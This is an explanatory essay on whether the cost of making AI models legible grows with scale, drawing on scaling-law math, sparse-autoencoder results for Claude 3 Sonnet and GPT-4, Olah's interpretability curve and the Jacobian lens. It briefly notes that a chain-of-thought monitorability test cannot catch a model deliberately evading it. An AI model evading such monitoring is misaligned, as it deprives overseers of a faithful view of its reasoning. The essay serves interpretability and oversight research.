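# Whether the cost of AI legibility rises or falls as models scale

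## What legibility means, how its cost is measured, and the first forecast

An AI system is legible to the degree that people, with the help of tools, can follow how it reaches its outputs. Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training process sets automatically. A developer can therefore produce a system that translates text or writes software without knowing how it does so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and the techniques for looking inside a network rest on major simplifying assumptions. These limits make it harder to design safety tests and to assign liability when a system causes harm.

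To make a model legible, a developer may have to accept a weaker model, use more computing power or pay people to do the reading. Researchers disagree about whether this cost rises or falls as models grow. A larger network has more to explain, which suggests that the cost rises. But a more capable network may also organise what it has learned into cleaner concepts, closer to the ones people use, which would lower the cost. The direction matters to anyone who might require legibility by law or contract, because a rule that is easy to meet today could be much harder to meet with larger models.

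Legibility also has narrower uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the word to AI agents, which are systems that plan and then act through software tools, and defines it as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can understand. Auditability is weaker because it requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log of an agent's commands makes the agent auditable, but the agent is not legible if a reviewer can read the whole log and still not know why it issued those commands.

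### The quantities involved

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to adjust them, usually measured in floating-point operations. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Developers count that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the right token. As compute rises, loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. This regularity makes it possible to discuss how much any change to a model,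 such as making it more legible, hurts performance at scale.

A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that represents some property of the input, for instance that a passage is in French. If every feature had its own neuron, a reader could catalogue a network neuron by neuron. But networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is called superposition, and it is a large part of why reading a network is laborious.

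Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. People can read this text without special tools, but it may not include the reasoning that led to the answer or action.

### Where the cost falls

Some methods reduce a model's capability because they restrict it during training, for example by allowing it far fewer connections or by making it route its predictions through named concepts. The restricted model predicts less well than an ordinary model trained on the same compute.

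Other methods leave training unchanged and put the cost on whoever interprets the finished model. This reading cost consists of labour and compute. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour inside a model. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before helping to start Anthropic, said that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He did not conclude that the labour must grow in proportion to the model, because networks repeat themselves. The circuit that detects curves in an image classifier, for example, contains many rotated copies of one mechanism, and recognising this simplified the analysis about fiftyfold. He also thought it would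 not be absurd to have a thousand people audit a model if the stakes were high enough.

The remaining cost of legibility comes from the extra text a model writes to show its reasoning, which takes compute to produce and time to read. Even a trace of fixed length takes more compute as models grow. In a model that uses all its parameters on every token, ten times the parameters means roughly ten times the compute per token.

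Researchers do not agree on whether long reasoning counts against legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats brevity as part of legibility, so its scores fall as a trace gets longer or repeats itself. A separate score measures whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, deliberately do not penalize length or wrong turns, as long as the key reasoning is present and understandable. Both choices are defensible, because extra text can supply a step the reader was missing or make that step harder to find.

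A developer can often lower the cost in one of these places by raising it in another. A model built for legibility costs more to train but should take less work to read. A written trace may make it unnecessary to examine the network's internals, provided that the trace is complete.

### Why coverage has to be equal

The cost of legibility can be meaningfully compared across scale only at equal coverage, which is the share of a model's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Most comparisons go wrong on this condition. Suppose an auditor spends a hundred hours on a small model and can explain 60% of its behaviour, then spends a hundred hours on a large one and can explain 20%. The cost of legibility has risen even though the hours spent are the same.

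As models grow, it becomes more tempting to accept explanations with less coverage. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) observes that an explanation must be short for people to interpret it, and that existing methods are not designed to describe the whole behaviour of a practical system. A short explanation of a very large system will generally leave things out.

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed that the legibility and coverage of written reasoning can differ widely. They score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided, and from 0 to 4 on coverage, meaning whether the text contains every non-trivial step that person would need to reach the answer. A language model does the scoring. To test it, they damaged chains of thought that had led to correct answers on hard questions. Encoding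 the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered legibility to between zero and half of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs, or the single most important step, lowered coverage but often left legibility high, because the remaining sentences were still readable. Under their rubric, an unreadable chain of thought can also earn full marks for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find all the steps there.

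Emmons and colleagues then scored five reasoning models from 2025 on difficult benchmarks, counting only correct answers, and every model averaged above 95% on both scales. This is encouraging, but the coverage scale measures whether the reasoning includes what a person would need, which may differ from what the network did. They set aside the stricter property, faithfulness to the model's internal process, because nobody can yet read that process well enough to check. Their test also isn't designed to catch a model that is trying to evade it.

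### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times more training compute a model built to be legible needs to match an unconstrained one. This single number allows the cost of legibility to be compared across scales.

Scaling laws supply the means to calculate it. Researchers commonly fit loss as a floor plus terms that shrink as a power of scale; Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for example, fit a floor, a term that falls with parameters and a term that falls with training tokens. When a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, the last two merge into one power of compute. So write C for training compute and let

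unconstrained loss = E + a·C^(−α)

legible-model loss = E + b·C^(−β)

Here E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. C is compute measured in multiples of a reference training run, so a and b are the amounts by which the two models' losses exceed the floor at that run's compute. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each excess shrinks as C grows.

An unconstrained model trained with compute C has an excess of a·C^(−α). The legible model matches it with some larger compute C′, for which b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α). Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), and dividing by C gives

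compute multiplier = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1)

Whether the multiplier for legibility grows with scale depends on the second factor. If β equals α, the exponent of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, legible models improve more slowly and the multiplier grows without limit. If β is larger, the multiplier shrinks with scale. Madsen and colleagues are drawing this distinction when they claim that their concept-trained models have a small fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

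An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the multiplier is to these parameters. If α and β are both 0.05 and b is 2% above a, the multiplier is 1.02 to the power of 20, or about 1.5. Closing a 2% gap in excess loss therefore takes about 50% more compute, because the curve is so flat at this exponent that halving the excess takes about a million times the compute. If β is instead 0.049, the multiplier grows by about 15% for every thousandfold rise in compute.

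| Illustrative case (α = 0.05) | Multiplier at the reference run | At 1,000 times the compute | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.051, b 2% above a | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| β = 0.050, b 2% above a | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| β = 0.049, b 2% above a | 1.50 | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| β = 0.045, b 2% above a | 1.55 | 3.35 | 7.21 |
| β = 0.050, b = a, legible floor higher by 2% of a | 1.50 | 1.77 | 2.26 |

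All five cases look nearly alike at the reference run. Telling them apart takes precise exponents over a wide range of compute, which are hard to obtain. Fits by Madsen and colleagues that leave out the floor give exponents between about 0.05 and 0.07 for their four families of models. Leaving out the floor tends to make the exponent look smaller, so these figures only show that 0.05 is a reasonable example value. For their ordinary autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time, the 90% interval is 0.060 ± 0.002. That interval is already wider than the difference between a constant multiplier and a slowly growing one in the table.

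The last row covers a case the formula leaves out. If the restriction makes some of the text permanently harder to predict, the legible model has a higher loss floor than the unconstrained one. The multiplier then rises even when the exponents are equal, slowly at first and steeply as the target loss nears the legible model's floor. No amount of compute can bring the legible model's loss down to that floor or below it. Over the first thousandfold increase in scale, this case is hard to distinguish from a slightly smaller exponent, but the two diverge widely at larger scales.

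Even if the multiplier stays constant, the extra dollar cost of legibility grows in proportion to the cost of the training run. At a multiplier of 1.5, a developer pays an extra $50 million for the legible version when the ordinary run costs $100 million, and an extra $500 million when it costs $1 billion.

The multiplier has two limits. It uses loss as a stand-in for capability, but two models with equal loss can differ on particular tasks. It also doesn't measure the effort of reading or the extra text in written reasoning, which need separate units. Reading can be measured in hours or compute at a stated coverage, and written reasoning in tokens per answer or accuracy lost at a fixed number of tokens.

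### The 2019 curve

The first forecast came before any of these measurements. In November 2019, Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, summarizing long conversations with Olah about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hubinger warns at the top that everything in the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views and may not match what Olah believes.

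In the post, Hubinger responds to the worry that interpretability will break down as AI becomes more powerful. He uses a curve that Olah liked to draw, which plots a model's interpretability against its strength. The curve starts high with linear regression, a very weak model whose coefficients anyone can read. It then falls because somewhat stronger models can't express the concepts their task calls for and rely on confused substitutes that only roughly match them. It rises again as models become able to form the proper concepts. The evidence for this rise came from image classifiers, where Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate network. He expected the rise to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he guessed, concepts would stay crisp but become alien, and interpretability would fall again.

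Inverting this forecast gives one for reading cost, which would rise, fall and then rise again. If so, two researchers could report opposite trends and both be right if they sampled different parts of the curve.

Hubinger doubted the final decline. He thought it came from assuming that the human reader has no help. He found it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or level off for an "amplified" overseer, a person whose abilities are extended by AI systems. Since the definition of legibility allows for tools, the right-hand end of the curve depends partly on how good the tools become.

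Even at the curve's best point, reading a network could take a lot of work. Olah pictured success as a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can understand, and that code might be as large as the entire Linux kernel. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked whether the code would have to reproduce the network's behaviour exactly or only capture its important elements. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied with a working standard that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. The team was not interested in readable approximations. This standard requires close to full coverage, which much later work has not attempted.

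Olah joined the discussion and called the post "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. Someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that had surpassed human players, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but supposed that it held abstractions human players lacked, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He expected models on the downward slope to have concepts that are extremely useful once learned but take "more and more effort" to learn. On that reading, models become gradually harder to understand as they pass human experts, rather than suddenly illegible. He also granted that his success with vision models might not carry over to models that were very large, worked with language or planned ahead, but pointed out that in 2013 many people had thought vision models impossible to understand too.

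Daniel Filan made the most searching criticism in a later review of the post. He argued that a system may use concepts that are easy to understand but not easy to recover from its workings. People understand their own concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in neural wiring. This matters for the cost of legibility because the curve describes how clear a model's concepts are, not how much work it takes to find them. Filan added that the team's published work relied on inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to scale. The comparison of AlexNet with InceptionV1 has a further weakness. InceptionV1 is the better classifier but has far fewer parameters, so the comparison provides some evidence about the effect of a model's strength but almost none about the effect of its size.

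Evidence from language models soon challenged the left-hand side of the curve. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post of December 2022, reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the diagram was wrong for language. Tiny image models had proved very hard to interpret, but tiny versions of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, had turned out fairly easy. The post suggests in reply that tiny transformers might sit to the left of the valley, with the large models of the day still inside it. A curve that fits either result is not much use for predicting costs. One commenter suggested that the total amount of capability people can explain might dip and recover with scale, even while the explained share of all capability keeps shrinking. This is the coverage problem again, and it means the forecast could be right about progress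 while the cost of a complete explanation still rises.

Olah replied to the same post, asking people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017, as a vague intuition. He still saw some trend of image networks becoming harder to understand and then easier, from simple digit classifiers up to InceptionV1, but said his observations were not rigorous or systematic. He also listed other possible explanations: the weaker models might have overfitted their small datasets, vision might be a special case, or the later models might just have less superposition.

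These explanations imply different effects of scale on the cost of legibility. If models are hard to read because their abstractions are confused, more capable models will be easier to read without any extra work by researchers. If the cause is superposition, the effect of scale is less clear. A larger network has more room for features but also more features worth storing, and Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody knew which effect would be stronger in very large models. By 2022 he thought superposition was the main source of difficulty in language models, where each feature appears so rarely that a network can pack many of them into the same space. For those models, the cost of legibility depends on how hard it is to separate the overlapping features.

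## Sparse autoencoders: reading the features of larger language models

In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, meaning how strongly the neuron responded, and wrote a short explanation of what activated it. It then used the explanation to predict the activations. Each explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

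According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. More capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. Whether scale made neurons easier or harder to explain therefore depended on which of the two models grew.

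High scores could also mislead. One neuron responded to the end of phrases such as "don't stop", yet an explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a score that gives far more weight to catching all of a neuron's activations than to avoiding false alarms. They add that the problem gets worse as the things being labelled become more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a neuron should respond to all and only the texts that refer to the stated concept and should causally affect how the model handles that concept. Because of superposition, many neurons could not meet this standard under any short label.

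### Why features overlap, and how to separate them

A space with m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more if small overlaps are acceptable. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the standard geometric result that when the directions far outnumber the dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them (the cosine of the angle between them) is at least about 1/√m. An arrangement in which every pair meets this bound can hold at most m(m+1)/2 directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 8.4 million directions, with overlaps of about 0.016.

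Overlaps this small do little harm as long as few features are active at once. Language meets this condition because most concepts are absent from most sentences. This sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features from the mixed activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that does this by learning to rewrite the first network's activity as a short list of entries from a large dictionary.

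Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version they trained at Anthropic. They run text through the language model and record its activity at one layer, which gives a vector x for each token. An encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets any negative results to zero. This produces a long list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector by adding up the active features:

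reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few features, and λ sets how much accuracy it trades for sparsity. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest activations for each token. This let them choose the number of active features directly and gave more accurate reconstructions at the same sparsity.

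Researchers then label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having a language model describe what they share. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, rate from 0 to 3 how well a proposed description fitted the text at each activation. For four features that the team picked because they were straightforward, the descriptions fitted the text closely at strong activations and less well at weak ones. These ratings test whether a feature responds *only* to its concept. The team found it much harder to test whether a feature responds to *every* instance of that concept, because nobody has an unbiased way to generate text about an abstract concept.

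### Claude 3 Sonnet: abstract features and missing boroughs

Eight months earlier, Anthropic had used the method on a transformer with a single layer and found shallow features, such as some that predicted biology nouns after "the" in a passage about biology. Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, and nobody knew whether the method would still work on it.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the activity halfway through Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. A random sample of 100 features was significantly easier to explain than a random sample of 100 neurons. The features also mostly didn't duplicate individual neurons, as 82% of those sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron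 in the earlier layers.

Some features were abstract. One responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responds to division by zero and invalid inputs. To test whether Sonnet uses this feature, the team increased its activation while Sonnet processed correct code, and Sonnet reported an error that wasn't there. When they reduced its activation on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another feature responds to functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to text in several languages and to pictures, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

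The largest dictionary was still far from complete. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept has its own feature depends mainly on how often it occurs in the training data. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that ever activate). A concept that appears once in a billion tokens should therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, because 65% of its 34 million features never activated.

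A model's features can capture a concept even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A reader could use that combination, but would first have to know to look for it.

There is no obvious point at which a dictionary is complete. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained some concepts, such as a group of earthquake features, with no counterpart in the smallest. The number of features an auditor finds in a model therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

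### GPT-4: what the reconstruction loses

About two weeks after the Sonnet results, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Better training had reduced the dead features to 7%, so although the dictionary was nominally half the size of Anthropic's, it had more live features. Some of the effort needed to read a model's features evidently comes from immature methods, and that part can fall quickly.

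The team fitted a formula for how reconstruction error falls as the number of features, n, grows. Error here means the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activity. For a given k, the error is a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of n. The values below are calculated from this formula.

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active per token | Error with 128 active per token |
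|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active features, the exponent is about −0.16, so halving the part of the error above the floor takes roughly 70 times as many features. With 128 active features it takes about 23 times as many, but someone then has four times as many features to read for each token. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to vectors that summarise scientific abstracts and found exponents of similar size, between 0.12 and 0.18, which were also steeper when more features were active.

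The floor matters more for coverage than the exponent does. On this fit, a dictionary that uses 32 features per token would leave a fifth of GPT-4's activity at this layer unexplained, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that the activity may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that no dictionary can compress. A reader loses nothing by ignoring noise, but if the unexplained part is structure, the method misses something that more compute won't recover. The fit doesn't show which it is.

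Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how much the missing part matters to the model. To measure that, the team replaced GPT-4's real activity at that layer with the dictionary's version and ran the rest of the model. Its loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In terms of the compute multiplier, restricting just one layer to its readable features means that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute normally needed for its performance.

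The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the substitution with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero. Zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute figure is lower because loss changes slowly with compute. At the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an illustration, a tenfold cut in compute raises the excess loss by only about 12%.

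Even the 10% figure overstates legibility, since it counts every feature whether or not anyone can say what it means. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on the small version of GPT-2. They automatically generated an explanation of each feature in terms of simple word patterns, used the explanations to predict the features' activity, and ran the model on those predictions. This captured more of the model than a table of adjacent word pairs would, though such a table is a weak baseline. The explanations were deliberately crude because the team needed a method that took little compute, so better explanations would presumably capture more.

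### Clearer features, costlier completeness

In discussing these results, people often conflate the claim that large models contain recognisable, abstract features with the claim that a complete reading takes more resources as models grow. Both can be true, though the first makes legibility sound easier to achieve and the second makes it sound harder.

The evidence for the first claim is strong if the claim is only that such features exist. Sonnet's code-error feature tracks a real concept and changes the model's behaviour in the way its label implies. It is much less clear that features become more recognisable with scale, as the curve that Hubinger attributed to Olah would suggest. The contrast between Sonnet and the one-layer model is suggestive, but the studies also used different dictionaries, and the most impressive features are ones that researchers went looking for. Gao and colleagues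 report something closer to the opposite. When they looked at random activations of their features, a large fraction did not fit a single meaning well, "especially in GPT-4". They think better techniques and larger dictionaries may fix this. Different experiments are needed to test whether the clear features resemble human concepts or are just describable by humans.

The second claim has better support because Gao and colleagues deliberately varied model size. They trained dictionaries on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and held the number of active features at 32. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

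Because of the worse exponent, how many more features a larger model needs depends on the required coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.16 for a small model and 0.14 for a large one. Halving it then takes 76 times as many features in the small model and 141 times as many in the large one. The ratio between the two dictionary sizes keeps growing as the required coverage rises. Complying with a rule that requires only a rough reading might therefore take little more effort for a large model than for a small one, but the difference could be vast if the rule requires a thorough reading.

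The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows faster than its dictionary, because it is proportional to the number of features times the amount of training data, and larger dictionaries need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of features, so total compute grew as n to the power 1.65. At that rate, going from 12 million live features to the billion needed for one-in-a-billion concepts would take about 1,500 times the compute. Gao and colleagues warn that this relation cannot hold indefinitely, because the number of examples per feature would keep falling. Templeton and colleagues assume instead that each feature needs a fixed number of examples, in which case compute grows as the square of n and the same increase would take about 7,000 times the compute. Both figures are for a single layer.

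Someone then has to label the features. Twelve million features is about 40 times the number of neurons that GPT-4 labelled in GPT-2, an exercise OpenAI called "quite compute intensive". Checking the labels adds to the cost. Gao and colleagues found it extremely expensive to measure false alarms by having GPT-4 simulate each feature, so they used word patterns instead. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used GPT-4o to write labels and a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, to test them, and still cut the number of test examples per feature from ten to six to save money. The price of running a given model tends to fall, so this part of the cost could shrink even as the number of features grows. The 2023 finding that better explainer models write better labels also suggests that this cost could fall. But if the error rate of cheap labels is unknown, the cost only shifts to whoever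 has to rely on them.

### Overlap as a source of capability

Liu and colleagues suggest that overlap between features may be part of what makes larger models better. This is a reason to doubt that larger networks will come to store their features separately, which would eventually make dictionaries unnecessary.

In the experiment, a toy network learned to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then recover it, with some features appearing far more often than others. One training setting controlled how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss depended on the total frequency of the features it ignored. With strong overlap, it stored all of the features, and its loss came from interference between them. This loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, because squared overlaps shrink at that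 rate. For the same m, networks with more overlap had lower loss.

Real language models look like the second case. Across four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between the vectors that represent different tokens in the final layer. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy network's exponent of −1. At that rate, doubling a model's width removes almost half of its size-dependent loss.

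This affects the compute multiplier. In the toy network, when feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent a and features don't overlap, loss falls with width as a power law with an exponent of about a − 1. Liu and colleagues find that token frequencies in language have an exponent close to 1. A network of this kind that kept its features separate would therefore gain little from extra width, and its disadvantage against an overlapping one would grow as the networks got larger. Developers can make a network easier to read by training it with few connections from the start, but if the toy network is a good guide, they should avoid removing the overlap too.

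The theory also helps explain how features can get clearer while a complete reading gets harder. In a wider model, any two features interfere less, so each is easier to pick out. But the number of features a model can hold at that low level of interference grows with the square of its width. This explanation is an extrapolation from the geometry, since Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and did not count abstract concepts in real models.

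They also acknowledge that they did not solve the toy network mathematically and that it has no equivalent of the layers in which a language model does most of its processing. They expect a change above roughly 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to add layers rather than width, so overlap may explain less about the largest models. They still propose that developers encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. A developer who does this will get a cheaper model, but one with more overlapping features per dimension, which works against legibility.

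### Reading only what a model could say

A complete reading takes a lot of resources and may not be necessary. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Anthropic's models for something much narrower, the concepts a model is in a position to put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if the activity at some layer changed slightly. They calculate this effect for a thousand prompts and average it. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one context and leaves a general disposition to mention a concept. The result is one direction in the model's activity for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers don't have to train a dictionary or label the directions, since each direction comes with its own word. Those are the two most resource-intensive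 steps in reading a model with sparse autoencoders.

The lens can show reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

About 25 of these directions are active at a time in the layers where the lens works, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. A sparse autoencoder that explained so little would count as a failure. Yet these directions have a disproportionate effect on the model's reports. The team split the vector for a concept into the part the lens can read, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping one concept for another in the readable part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally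 strong swap in the remainder.

Removing the readable part showed which abilities depend on it. Under the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected. So the lens covers little of the computation but much of the deliberate reasoning, which may be the part an overseer most wants to see. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with sparse autoencoder features, the features it missed mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. Much of the effort of building a complete dictionary may go into describing that kind of activity.

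The rest may still matter. The lens has a direction only for concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they cannot rule out that it is missing real content there. Because it is limited to existing words, the lens is also poorly suited to revealing the alien concepts that Olah expected in models beyond human level.

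The count of 25 may also overstate the number of distinct ideas. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the paper's title, commented on it with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the active tokens are near-synonyms or facets of one thing. Later analyses by the Anthropic team found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. A person can check six ideas far more easily than the hundreds of features in a typical dictionary reading.

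Most of the results, including the main coverage figures, are for Sonnet 4.5, but Gurnee and colleagues confirmed key findings on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They also found that larger models, when told to think about something while copying unrelated text, tended to show the concept in the lens more often. Larger models might have more readable thoughts, or they might just be better at following an odd instruction. This result isn't enough to tell whether the readable share of the computation grows or shrinks with size. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so researchers outside Anthropic could now measure that share across a family of model sizes.

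## Vision models and AlphaZero: whether better systems think more like people

People can often describe a feature in a language model, but that is weak evidence that the model shares their concepts, since it learned from human writing. Image models and game-playing programs allow closer comparisons, because researchers can show a person and the system the same photograph or chess position and check whether the two organise it alike. If more capable systems organise things more as people do, each feature should take less effort to understand. The 2019 forecast was that this would happen up to about human level, and that the systems' abstractions would then become increasingly alien.

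### Agreement between models

The best-known claim of this kind is about models resembling one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same world behind them.

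A network represents each input as a vector. Vectors from two networks can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and their axes mean different things. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They give both networks the same n items and find, for each item i, the k items whose vectors lie closest to it in network A and in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

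overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Identical neighbourhoods score 1, and unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1). When a vision model is compared with a language model, the vision model gets pictures and the language model gets their captions.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide set of tasks resembled one another closely, while weak models varied more. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, though they had trained only on text. The highest agreement score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means that they shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

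They propose three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised case, for models that learn to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together. The inner product of the two vectors then approaches, up to a constant,

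log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, with no information lost, these frequencies would be the same in pictures as in text, and both models would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

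None of this establishes that models are converging on human concepts. Two laboratory instruments could give identical measurements of how alike various wines are, even if no taster would group the wines that way. Huh and colleagues do offer some evidence of a connection to human perception. Language models represent colours at distances that resemble those in human colour perception, and earlier work found that the resemblance grew with scale. But they warn that researchers often set out to build human-like systems, which could produce a resemblance even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They add that a system built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all.

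Agreement between models could still lower the cost of legibility. If a new model organised its inputs much like an old one, an auditor could reuse many of the old labels. How much work this would save depends on how detailed the agreement is.

### How much of the agreement is real

Part of the measured convergence comes from the measurement methods. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two distortions that grow with model size. One affects centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once. Even between unrelated networks, the CKA score rises roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the vector width and n is the number of items. The other occurs because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

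To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, τ, becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

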